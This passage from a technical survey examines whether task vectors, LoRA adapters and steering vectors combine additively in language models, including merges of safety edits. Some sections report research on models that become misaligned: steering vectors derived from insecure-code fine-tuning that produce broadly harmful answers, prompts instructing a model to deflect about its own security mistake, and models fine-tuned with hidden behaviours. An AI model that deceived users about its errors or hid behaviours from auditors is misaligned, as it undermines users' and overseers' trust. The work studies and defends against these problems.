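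*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this disagreement while also accounting for the size of each change. For each weight, it divides the square of the average change by the average of the squared changes. The result is about 0.98 for changes of +0.4 and +0.3, and 0.02 for +0.4 and −0.3. The paper notes that two identical task vectors show no disagreement, however large their shared change is and whatever it does to the model. The ratio compares vectors and does not directly measure behaviour.

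TIES-Merging, a widely used method, tries to resolve conflicts before combining the vectors. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) describes it as pruning small updates and resolving disagreements over sign. For each weight, it works as follows:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. Choose the sign with the larger total change across the vectors.
3. Average the remaining changes that have this sign and ignore the others.

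With TIES, each task vector's contribution to the merged model depends on all the others. If three vectors change a weight by +0.4, −0.3 and +0.02, plain addition gives +0.12. TIES drops the 0.02, chooses the positive sign and gives +0.4. If a developer then adds a fourth vector with a change of −0.2, the negative changes total 0.5, so the sign flips and TIES gives −0.25. The plain sum would change by only −0.2.

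Removing sign conflicts does not reliably improve the merged model. In tests by Liu, Qian and colleagues, TIES raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks from 70.32% to 72.73%. But on eight language-understanding tasks in Llama 3 8B, it scored lower than plain task arithmetic, 59.46% to 62.81%. *One Model to Translate Them All?* likewise reports that merging methods developed for image models often fail to carry over to large language models.

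### Training task vectors to interfere less

Developers can also reduce interference during fine-tuning, by adding a penalty to the training loss. A natural penalty is the average of

|∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀτ|²

over inputs x from the other tasks. To first order, this is the squared change that the new task vector causes on inputs it should leave alone. An existing method called τJp does this and works well. On the eight image tasks, Liu, Qian and colleagues report 86.74% for it in ViT-B/32, compared with 70.32% for ordinary task vectors. However, the developer of each task vector needs data from all the other tasks, which may be private or may not exist yet. Three methods from 2026 avoid this.

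*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) replaces the data with statistics. In a linearised model, the penalty equals τᵀGτ, where the matrix G depends only on the other tasks' inputs and the pre-trained weights. Someone with access to the data can compute G once and share it. G has a row and a column for every weight in the model, so the paper approximates it with two much smaller matrices per layer. Computing these for all eight image tasks took about four minutes.

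The method made ViT-B/32 far less sensitive to the coefficient. The sum reached 85.8% with a coefficient of 1 and 86.0% with the best one. The method is "dataless" only for the person doing the fine-tuning, because each dataset's owner still has to compute and release the statistics.

Liu, Qian and colleagues remove that requirement by using public data in place of data from the other tasks. The simplest version of their method penalises the average squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and pre-trained models on this public data. They prove that this penalty limits interference in a linearised model if the public data covers the weight directions to which the other tasks are sensitive. With ImageNet as the public data and ordinary fine-tuning, this version raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 with the summed task vectors from 70.32% to 82.24%. When the sum was added with a coefficient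 of 1, accuracy rose from 20.07% to 75.76%.

The choice of public data matters more than its quantity. In a linearised version of the experiment, 128 images worked almost as well as the full datasets. But replacing the images with random noise gave 72.57%, slightly below the 74.86% for linearised fine-tuning without a penalty.

Both groups also tested language models. The table shows average scores in percent. Liu, Qian and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the public data and the simple version of the penalty.

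| Model and tasks | Ordinary vectors, added | With the penalty, added | Best method using other tasks' data | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, six tasks (Porrello) | 75.7 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, seven tasks (Liu, Qian) | 41.07 | 43.02 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, seven tasks (Liu, Qian) | 49.39 | 51.20 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, eight tasks (Liu, Qian) | 62.81 | 74.48 | 75.01 | 87.30 |

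The gain in Llama 3 8B was substantial, but the combined model still scored almost 13 points below the separate models. The penalty lengthened training by 60% and lowered the average score of the separate models from 87.30 to 86.27, while memory use stayed the same. In the smaller Llama models, the gain was only about 2 points. Porrello and colleagues' method added 12% to the memory needed for linearised fine-tuning of an image model, on top of the overhead of linearisation itself.

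OrthoReg, a method from Liu, Yin and colleagues, penalises overlap between the columns of each weight change while training on a single task, and uses no outside data or statistics. They argue that this also tends to make vectors for different tasks orthogonal. With OrthoReg, adding the task vectors in ViT-B/32 gave 73.41% accuracy, up from 70.32%, and the combined model kept 93.93% of single-task accuracy, up from 77.56%.

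The second increase is misleadingly large, since the share of accuracy kept can rise simply because the separate models have become weaker. Dividing the sum's accuracy by the share kept suggests that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 91% to about 78%. In ViT-L/14, the share kept reached 100.08%, which the paper interprets as a near-total absence of interference, but by the same estimate the separate models had lost about 6 points of accuracy.

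### Testing additivity in language models

None of these benchmark scores measures an interaction term. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured additivity directly in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics, code, translation and safe responses. For each prompt, they measured how each vector alone changed the next-token logits, then added both changes to the unedited model's logits to predict the effect of using the vectors together. Each vector had the same coefficient alone and in combination, and they tested 36 pairs of coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2. They converted the logits to probabilities and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions, then divided it by the divergence between the combined model and the unedited one. A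 ratio of 0% means that the effects on the logits add exactly. They also rescaled the task vectors to the same length, so that short vectors would not look more additive just because they change the model less.

On code prompts, the ratio for a code vector depended on what they added to it:

| Added to the code vector | Ratio |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.4% |
| A mathematics vector | 2.5% |
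| A safety vector | 8.5% |
| A second code vector from another training run | 9.3% |

These percentages understate the departures, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two distributions. A ratio of 8.5% therefore corresponds to a prediction error about 29% as large as the combined edit's effect (√0.085 ≈ 0.29). For mathematics, the error is about 16%.

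Zhu and colleagues had expected vectors for the same task to add almost perfectly, so the result for two code vectors surprised them. Adding two similar vectors is close to doubling one of them, so any failure of homogeneity appears as an interaction. In measures of sign conflict, by contrast, similar vectors look ideal. They also found that comparisons of the weights and the training data failed to predict which new pairs of tasks would interact most.

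The same pair of vectors could be nearly additive on one kind of prompt and far from additive on another. For the safety and translation vectors, the ratio was 3.8% on mathematics prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts. The code vector interacted more strongly with the safety vector than with the mathematics vector, by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. The differences on code prompts and general instructions also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Llama 3.1 8B and in a small model with all its weights fine-tuned.

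Prompt formatting also affected the result. On 60 public code prompts, the two pairs differed by 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used in fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template not used in fine-tuning, it was 12.5 points. Follow-up work traced the fall to the denominator of the ratio. The fine-tuning template greatly increased the effects of the separate vectors, so the interaction was still present but made up a smaller share of the total.

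These figures mostly concern the first token of the answer. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference answers to code prompts, a difference of 3.7 points remained. Tests of whether the generated code worked were too noisy to show whether the vectors interacted.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether such interactions cause merges to fail. At each layer, Zhu calculated the interaction term in the residual stream from four runs of the model and subtracted it, leaving exactly the activations that additivity predicts. In merges whose performance had collapsed, removing the entire interaction term repaired none of the damage. The collapse came from the changes that each task vector makes on its own.

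This agrees with the results for linearised CLIP models, which lose accuracy even though their task vectors do not interact. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to test each task vector alone on the other tasks' inputs, at the strength planned for the combination. This can expose damage that a test on the vector's own task would miss.

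## Linearity within layers and in the whole network

Two studies of fine-tuned models seem to contradict each other, in large part because they tested different properties. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that networks behave almost linearly at every layer when researchers average the weights of two fine-tuned models. Dai and colleagues found that whole Llama 2 models respond to weight edits in a clearly non-linear way, although their individual layers are close to linear.

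### Averaging the weights of two models

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pre-trained model, and let f_ℓ(θ) be the activations after layer ℓ. Cross-task linearity means that

f_ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf_ℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ₂)

for every layer and every α between 0 and 1. In other words, averaging the weights approximately averages the activations.

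Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, fine-tuned on digits rotated by different angles, and on ResNet-18, an image network, fine-tuned on different classes of photograph. They measured the cosine similarity between the averaged model's activations and the average of the two models' activations. They also measured the length of the averaged model's activations along the predicted direction, divided by the predicted length. The cosine similarity was close to 1 at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the length ratio was close to 1 at α = 0.5. The two fine-tuned models' activations were less similar to each other, so the models were not near-copies.

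They also tested task vectors in larger image models and in T5, using the formula

f_ℓ(θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)) ≈ ½f_ℓ(θ₀ + 2λτ₁) + ½f_ℓ(θ₀ + 2λτ₂).

This also held approximately, but it does not test additivity, because each vector is twice as strong alone as in the combination. It implies additivity only if halving a vector also halves its effect.

Zhou and colleagues took two models, each with its own task, and averaged their activations at the ninth block of ViT-B/32. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the pre-trained model, which then performed well on both tasks. With activations from only one of the models, it could do only that model's task.

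Cross-task linearity was stronger with more pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. Fine-tuning for longer, or on two tasks that were more alike, made little difference.

### Linear layers in a non-linear model

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on mathematics, coding and Chinese–English translation. To test homogeneity, they applied each task vector τ at eleven strengths from 0 to 1. For each pair of strengths α and β, they calculated

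d(α, β) = |f(θ₀ + ατ) − f(θ₀ + βτ)| / |f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀)|.

If effects are proportional to strength, d equals |α − β|. The Non-linearity Score is the sum of (d − |α − β|)² over all 121 pairs. It is zero only if the output moves in a straight line, by the same amount at each step. The score involves only one task vector, so it can't show whether two vectors add.

| Model | Whole model | Layer | Attention block | Feedforward block |
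|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 2.11 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In Llama 2 7B, these scores correspond to a typical error in d of about 0.15 for the whole model, 0.04 for a layer and 0.01 for an attention block. The figures for layers are averages. In both Llama models the standard deviation is more than twice the average, so a few layers are probably much less linear than the rest.

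Qwen 2.5 7B has the highest whole-model score because its output changes abruptly. At half strength, the distance between its output and the fine-tuned model's was still 73% of the unedited model's distance, whereas a linear change would have reduced it to 50%. At a strength of 0.6, it had dropped to 43%.

For combinations, Dai and colleagues used a measure called the projection distance. Let F(τ) be the change in output caused by τ. For two task vectors with coefficients α₁ and α₂, the predicted change is

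p = α₁F(τ₁) + α₂F(τ₂).

The projection distance is

|1 − average of (F(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) · p / |p|²)|,

with the average taken over inputs. When both coefficients are 1, this tests additivity alone. With smaller coefficients it also tests homogeneity, because p scales down effects measured at full strength. Layers, attention blocks and feedforward blocks all had lower projection distances than whole models, for sums of two and of three task vectors.

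Projection distance misses some errors. If the predicted change is (1, 0) and the actual change is (1, 1), the projection distance is zero, although the error is as large as the prediction. An overshoot on some inputs can also cancel an undershoot on others. The parts were also more linear than the whole network when measured by cosine similarity, which detects errors at right angles to the prediction.

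Dai and colleagues also found that the parts had lower projection distances with three task vectors than with two. This comparison is unreliable because they used coefficients up to 1 for pairs but only up to 0.7 for triples.

### How both results can be true

Averaging two fine-tuned models halves their task vectors, so a network can pass the averaging test perfectly even if its task vectors don't add linearly at full strength. Suppose an output equals (x + y)², where x and y are the strengths of two task vectors. Each fine-tuned model outputs 1, and so does every weighted average of the two, because the strengths still sum to 1. But adding both vectors at full strength gives 4, when linear addition would give 2.

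Zhou and colleagues prove that, to second order, the error from averaging is at most

½α(1 − α)λ|θ₁ − θ₂|²,

where λ is the largest curvature of the output with respect to the weights. For two orthogonal task vectors of equal length, this limit is at most a quarter of the corresponding limit on the interaction at full strength. They also derive a result about sums of task vectors, assuming that cross-task linearity carries over from one pair of models to another. If the property holds for single task vectors with coefficients up to 1, the result covers sums of two with coefficients up to only one third.

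**Errors in predicted changes are harder to see when complete activations are compared.** Zhou and colleagues compared complete activations, and most of each activation may be present before any edit. Dai and colleagues compared changes from the pre-trained model. Suppose the original activation has length 10, the predicted change has length 1, and the error in that prediction has length 0.5, with all three vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between prediction and result is then 0.999 for the complete activations but 0.89 for the changes.

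To test individual layers and blocks, Dai and colleagues ran the pre-trained model once, recorded the inputs to each layer or block, and gave the edited versions the same inputs. These tests leave out any error that an edit to one layer causes in the next. Consider a chain of 32 layers, the number in Llama 2 7B, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight of 1. Each layer is exactly linear in its weight when its input is fixed. If a task vector raises every weight by 5%, the chain's output rises by 376%, since 1.05³² is about 4.76. At half strength, each weight rises by 2.5% and the output rises by 120%, which is 32% of the full effect instead of half.

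In Dai and colleagues' results, the layers look more linear than the whole model because the inputs were fixed. The fixed inputs don't explain the contrast with Zhou and colleagues, who ran complete networks and let errors pass from layer to layer. That contrast probably comes from the weaker edits and the use of complete activations, and perhaps from the choice of models, since Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work.

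The two sets of results also agree more than their descriptions suggest. In whole Llama 2 models, the joint change was much closer to the predicted direction than the separate changes were to each other, and Dai and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier work. Neither group tested the differences between the studies one at a time, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

### Choosing merging weights layer by layer

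Dai and colleagues used the near-linearity of layers to choose a separate coefficient for each task vector in each layer. Ideally, a merged layer would respond to mathematics inputs like the mathematics model and to code inputs like the coding model. If the layer is linear, the squared difference between its outputs and those models' outputs is a quadratic function of the coefficients, so solving a small set of linear equations gives the best values without a search.

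Suppose the mathematics vector shifts a layer's output by a distance of 2 on mathematics inputs, where the shift is wanted, and by 1 on code inputs, where it is not. If the two task vectors shift the output in perpendicular directions, the squared error due to the mathematics coefficient α is 4(1 − α)² + α², which is smallest at α = 0.8.

The method needs about 30 examples per task and no training. The table shows average scores for models that combine all three tasks.

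| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 48.65 | 50.14 |
| Ordinary task arithmetic | 39.59 | 48.24 |
| Coefficients for each layer | 42.68 | 50.80 |
| Coefficients for each attention and feedforward block | 42.88 | 51.05 |
| Same formula applied to the whole model | 35.95 | 50.68 |
| Coefficients for each attention head and feedforward block | 8.16 | 22.59 |

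The best version scored about 3 points higher than ordinary task arithmetic and less than 1 point higher than TIES, which scored 42.12 in the 7B model. For coding and translation alone, ordinary task arithmetic did better in both models.

The formula can fail badly where linearity doesn't hold. Applied to the whole 7B model for mathematics and translation, it gave coefficients of 3.43 and −1.54 in one trial. The average score over three trials was 13.4, compared with 54.7 for ordinary task arithmetic. Linearity doesn't guarantee a good merge either. Individual attention heads were also close to linear, but merging them separately gave the worst results. Dai and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gives the same head different roles in different models, so no compromise between them works.

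### A steering vector as a change of bias

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where the bias b is the same for every input. As Xu and colleagues point out, adding a steering vector αv to the output is the same as adding αv to b. Changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by ΔWx, which depends on the input.

A steering vector is equivalent to a bias only if it is added at every token, because a bias acts on all of them. Where it is added also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that a trained bias usually acts before a block's output joins the residual stream, and a steering vector afterwards. In a standard transformer, a bias on the attention output also affects the feedforward block in the same layer, but a vector added at the end of that layer does not.

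Some weight changes are nearly steering vectors. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common form of fine-tuning that restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, ΔW = uaᵀ for two vectors u and a, so

ΔWx = (a · x)u.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The direction u is fixed, and the input determines how much of it the layer adds.

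More complex adapters can behave the same way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that LoRA adapters added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of vectors pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions.

Fixed vectors can also achieve much of what fine-tuning does. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning roughly as much as full fine-tuning did for nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, perhaps because what it adds can vary with the input.

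### Turning weight changes into steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert LoRA adapters into steering vectors, the reverse of the conversion by Perin and colleagues. The method works as follows:

1. Train one adapter for each behaviour, and let sₖ be the strength of adapter k.
2. For a given prompt, calculate how fast the activations at a chosen layer change as sₖ rises from zero. This derivative is a direction in activation space.
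3. Average the derivative over many prompts to get a steering vector vₖ.
4. Add s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … to the activations.

The conversion introduces two errors. The derivative ignores curvature, including any interaction between adapters. Kunda and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error that grows with the square of the strengths. Averaging over prompts also discards how the adapter's effect varies with the input. If an adapter adds 3u on some prompts and u on an equal number of others, the steering vector is 2u, which is too weak for the first group and too strong for the second.

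They also propose HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction matrix to the weights for each combination of behaviours. For two behaviours at full strength, training pushes the combined model's log-probabilities towards

log p₀ + (log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₂ − log p₀),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here p₀ comes from the unedited model, and p₁ and p₂ come from the models with one adapter each. The target is therefore additivity in log-probabilities. Converting the corrections into steering vectors gives an extra vector for each combination, which the engineer adds only when those behaviours are used together.

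The experiments used three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table shows how often a classifier detected a requested style, as a percentage averaged over the three styles. The average includes each style used alone, paired with each of the others, and combined with both.

| Model | Adapters merged directly | Summed vectors, every layer | Summed vectors, one layer | One layer, with extra vectors for combinations | Best other steering method |
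|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

These averages mix single and combined styles, so they can show the minimum rate at which each style appeared in combination, but they don't measure additivity. In Qwen, steering at every layer produced analogies 69.8% of the time, bullet points 89.2% and archaic language 70.2%. Single-style tests make up a quarter of each average. Even if every vector worked perfectly alone, the styles must have appeared in at least about 60%, 86% and 60% of the combined tests. These are raw rates, though, and some answers would contain bullet points without steering.

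The extra vectors have no effect when only one style is in use, so all their benefit must come from combinations. In Qwen, the 9.3-point gain in the overall average corresponds to a gain of about 12 points in the combined tests. Summing the separate vectors therefore left room for improvement, although the gain was small in Mistral and negligible in Gemma.

In Mistral and Gemma, the approximation itself often failed. Merging the adapters directly produced analogies 77.5% of the time in Mistral and 62.3% in Gemma, but applying the corresponding steering vectors at every layer produced them only 0.3% of the time in both models. At that rate, the vector for analogies can have worked at most about 1.2% of the time on its own, so interference from the other vectors was not the main problem.

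### Weight edits and steering vectors together

According to Kunda and colleagues, earlier work showed that contrastive steering vectors can be combined with fine-tuning. This is evidence that the two methods can work together, but it does not show that their effects add.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained both kinds of edit at once. Their steering is a small learned function of the activations instead of a fixed vector. In a simplified version, a block computes x + WF(x), where F(x) is the feedforward layer's inner activations. Changing W by B and then applying a steering matrix A gives

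(I + A)(x + (W + B)F(x)),

where I is the identity matrix. Expanding this produces the cross-term ABF(x), which appears only when both edits are present. A fixed vector added after the block would produce no such term at that point, although later layers could still cause an interaction.

Training the two edits together without constraints barely improved on training either one alone, because both learned to change the activations in similar directions. With a penalty that kept them orthogonal, the combination beat the better single method by up to 3.8%. Since each edit adapted to the other during training, this result doesn't show what happens when a developer combines edits made separately.

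The four-condition test would directly measure the interaction between a weight edit and a steering vector that were made separately, as long as the engineer uses the same vector in both steered conditions. A new vector extracted from the fine-tuned model may steer better, but using it changes one of the edits, so the test would no longer measure the interaction between the original two.

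## What happens when safety edits are combined

Measuring the interaction between two safety edits requires testing the unedited model, each edit alone and both edits together, but most studies run only some of these four tests. Many researchers apply one edit and record how it changes behaviours outside its target, which reveals side effects but not interactions. Others apply two edits and check whether the model has both desired properties. One large study applies edits in both orders and compares the results. Perin and colleagues, who tested vectors against evil, hallucination and sycophancy, are unusual in having tested the unedited model, each edit alone and the combination. Still, the published scores in several other studies are enough to show that effects didn't add, or to compare a merged model with a linear prediction.

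### Side effects of a single steering vector

To predict how sycophantic a model will be with two steering vectors, a developer first has to know how each vector changes sycophancy alone, even if neither targets it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such side effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and also to remove refusal, as a test of robustness. Some of their five methods add a vector, while others remove a direction from the activations. They compared steered and unsteered scores on 18 datasets and summarised the side effects of each edit as

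entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

where the average covers the datasets that the edit did not target.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. For these, entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models.

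The same edit could have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama more with right-leaning ones. One version of this edit acted only on prompts whose activations resembled a chosen pattern, a restriction that usually reduces side effects. In Llama, that version still left the model partly willing to comply with harmful requests, much more biased, and less accurate on moral questions.

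Entanglement is a poor predictor of how edits combine because squaring removes the sign of each change. If one vector raises a sycophancy score by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, they have the same entanglement on that dataset, but if their effects add, they cancel. A developer needs the signed change on each dataset, which Siu and colleagues also report.

Side effects can occur even within the behaviour that a vector targets. *Beacon* (2025) describes steering Qwen 2.5 7B against sycophancy on 45 test items. Accuracy rose from 66.67% to 75.76%, but the share of failures involving hedged sycophancy, a subtler form of agreement, grew from 26.67% to 63.64%. These percentages imply that such failures rose from about four to about seven, while total failures fell from 15 to about 11. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that steering may have replaced some obvious sycophancy with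 a less obvious kind.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) looks for an explanation by comparing the model's activations with reference patterns for neighbouring behaviours such as speculation, overclaiming and concession. These patterns helped distinguish the cases where steering rescued an answer from those where it did harm. This correlation doesn't prove that shifts in the neighbouring behaviours caused the harm.

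A vector made from a narrow task can have much broader effects. Researchers first saw this problem in fine-tuning, where training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied it in steering vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the differences in activations to get a steering vector for each layer. Adding these vectors to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, while the unsteered model gave almost none. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers.

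The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength and then fell. Cao and colleagues counted a harmful answer only if it was coherent, and very strong steering makes the output degenerate, so the fall does not mean the model became safe again.

All of these experiments change one thing at a time, so their results can be used to make an additive prediction but not to test it.

### Adding back safety lost in fine-tuning

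Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusal of harmful requests even when the training data is harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to undo this damage by adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. They made the vector by training Llama 2 7B Chat to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracting the resulting unsafe weights from the original ones:

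δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe.

They then fine-tuned the chat model separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. They added δ_safe at half strength to each resulting model. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers to 550 harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4.

| Type of fine-tuning | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | With the safety vector added |
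|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 |
| All weights | 2.18 | 22.16 | 4.68 |

Adding the vector lowered the fine-tuned models' task performance by an average of only 2.41% with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning. The vector came partly from the question set used to test safety, which could exaggerate its benefit, but it also reduced harmful answers on a benchmark with different categories. On that benchmark, the rate for the LoRA models fell from 18.21% to 5.85%, compared with 1.53% for the original model. The vector was less effective in Vietnamese, where the rate fell from 53.59% to 27.39%.

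Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report the fourth condition, the original chat model with the safety vector added, but their figures still rule out additivity on this scale. The original model gives harmful answers 2.18% of the time, so the vector alone can lower its rate by at most 2.18 points. If the effects were additive, the LoRA models with the vector added would give harmful answers at least 31.39% of the time. The measured rate was 13.22%, at least 18 points lower than additivity predicts. With full fine-tuning, the gap is at least 15 points in the same direction.

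This interaction may come entirely from the measurement scale. In the LoRA models, the vector lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 1.2. If it did the same in the original chat model, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 2.18% to about 0.7%, or from 12 in 550 to about four. The effects may therefore add in log-odds, but only the fourth test could confirm it.

In this case, the failure of additivity is useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the fine-tuned weights as

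θ_chat + δ_task − λδ_safe,

where δ_task is the intended change and λ measures the accidental loss of safety. Adding γδ_safe reduces that loss to (λ − γ)δ_safe. On this account, the vector helps a great deal when there is damage to repair and has little to do when there is none, which is what a developer wants from a repair.

Later methods try to restore safety with less harm to the new skills. *LSSF* (2026) splits the safety vector into a part that carries safety and a part that impairs general performance, and adds only the first. *EnchTable* (2025) scales the safety vector to a length comparable with the task vector's, then reduces it further where the two interfere. *SafeMERGE* (2025) takes only the layers whose safety has degraded and merges them with the matching layers of a safe model. In tests on four language models, it reports a better balance of safety and task performance than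 other defences.

In EnchTable and SafeMERGE, the safety edit depends on the fine-tuned model, so a developer who fine-tunes the model again gets a different safety edit and has to repeat the tests.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, without using a safety vector. This reduces the loss of safety while still improving performance on the new task. An equal merge applies the fine-tuning at half strength, so the method uses one edit rather than combining two. It is most useful when weakening the fine-tuning shrinks the loss of safety faster than the gain in skill.

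None of these repairs guarantees that the model will still answer harmless requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Subtracting an unwanted trait can also weaken a model's other abilities. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting bias aggressively often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks.

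### Steering a misaligned model towards honesty

Steering can also counteract a harmful prompt or harmful fine-tuning. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made an honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B from 50 scenarios. In each one, the prompt told the model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. One version of the prompt ended by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other ended by telling it to deflect. The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting activations and took the vector's direction from it.

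They compared ordinary steering with two selective methods, which change an activation only if it falls below a threshold along the honesty direction. One method moves the activation to a target typical of honest answers, much as Stolfo and colleagues' method does for format instructions. The other reflects the activation across the threshold, so activations further below it move further.

When the prompt told the model to be dishonest, all three methods raised honesty to about 62 to 77 out of 100, and coherence stayed at about 87 to 89. Ordinary steering damaged general capabilities the most and made long conversations more repetitive.

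The same honesty vector also worked when fine-tuning had caused the dishonesty. It restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. On AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, it doubled the rate at which testers discovered those behaviours. Herbster and colleagues extracted the vector from the aligned model and reused it on the misaligned ones, so a steering vector made separately from the weight edits still produced the intended behaviour when combined with them.

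They do not calculate an interaction term, but the selective methods should produce a large one. The edit does little in an honest model, where most tokens lie above the threshold, and much more in a dishonest model, where many more tokens lie below it. A test on the aligned model alone would therefore mainly show that the edit is harmless there, and would provide little evidence of how well it corrects a misaligned model.

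### Merging models with different safety goals

Researchers had shown by 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Merging can also fail when every model has had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two versions with four methods, including a plain average of the weights.

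If effects were additive and proportional to strength, averaging the weights would also average the two models' scores. The "linear prediction" in the table is that average, and all figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unedited | Grading model | Refusal model | Linear prediction | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct harm grades | 0.3 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 38.9 | 12.7 |
| Jailbreaks refused | 28.7 | 0.8 | 88.0 | 44.4 | 81.1 |
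| Harmless requests answered | 92.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 81.0 |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusal but lost most of the grading. TIES-Merging, which resolves sign disagreements between edits, did even worse at grading, with 0.6% correct. Two edits that both seem to improve safety can also have opposite effects on the same behaviour. Training the grading model to recognise harm cut its refusal of jailbreaks from 28.7% to 0.8%, probably because it learned to respond with a grade.

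Choudhary and colleagues did not test either vector alone at half strength, so the gap between prediction and result can't be read as an interaction term. It could come from interference between the two vectors, from a failure of homogeneity (halving a vector doesn't halve its effect), or from both.

Their explanation is that the refusal vector was much larger. It was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, after training on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading vector. The two vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so opposing directions were not the cause.

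To check whether unequal amounts of training data explained the collapse, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples. The plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, though it now refused 58.8% of jailbreaks. A method that randomly drops part of each task vector before applying TIES graded 20.0% correctly but refused only 29.2%. Unequal amounts of data therefore can't explain the whole collapse. Merging the original vectors after scaling them to equal length would test the explanation more directly, but they leave this to future work.

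In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had better results with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained five versions of each model on human or AI preferences between answers. Three targeted helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness respectively, and two targeted pairs of these goals. The table compares the scores of a model made by averaging the five versions' parameters with the average of their separate scores, which is the linear prediction if all five count equally. Higher scores are better, and the last measure tests whether the model avoids refusing harmless requests.

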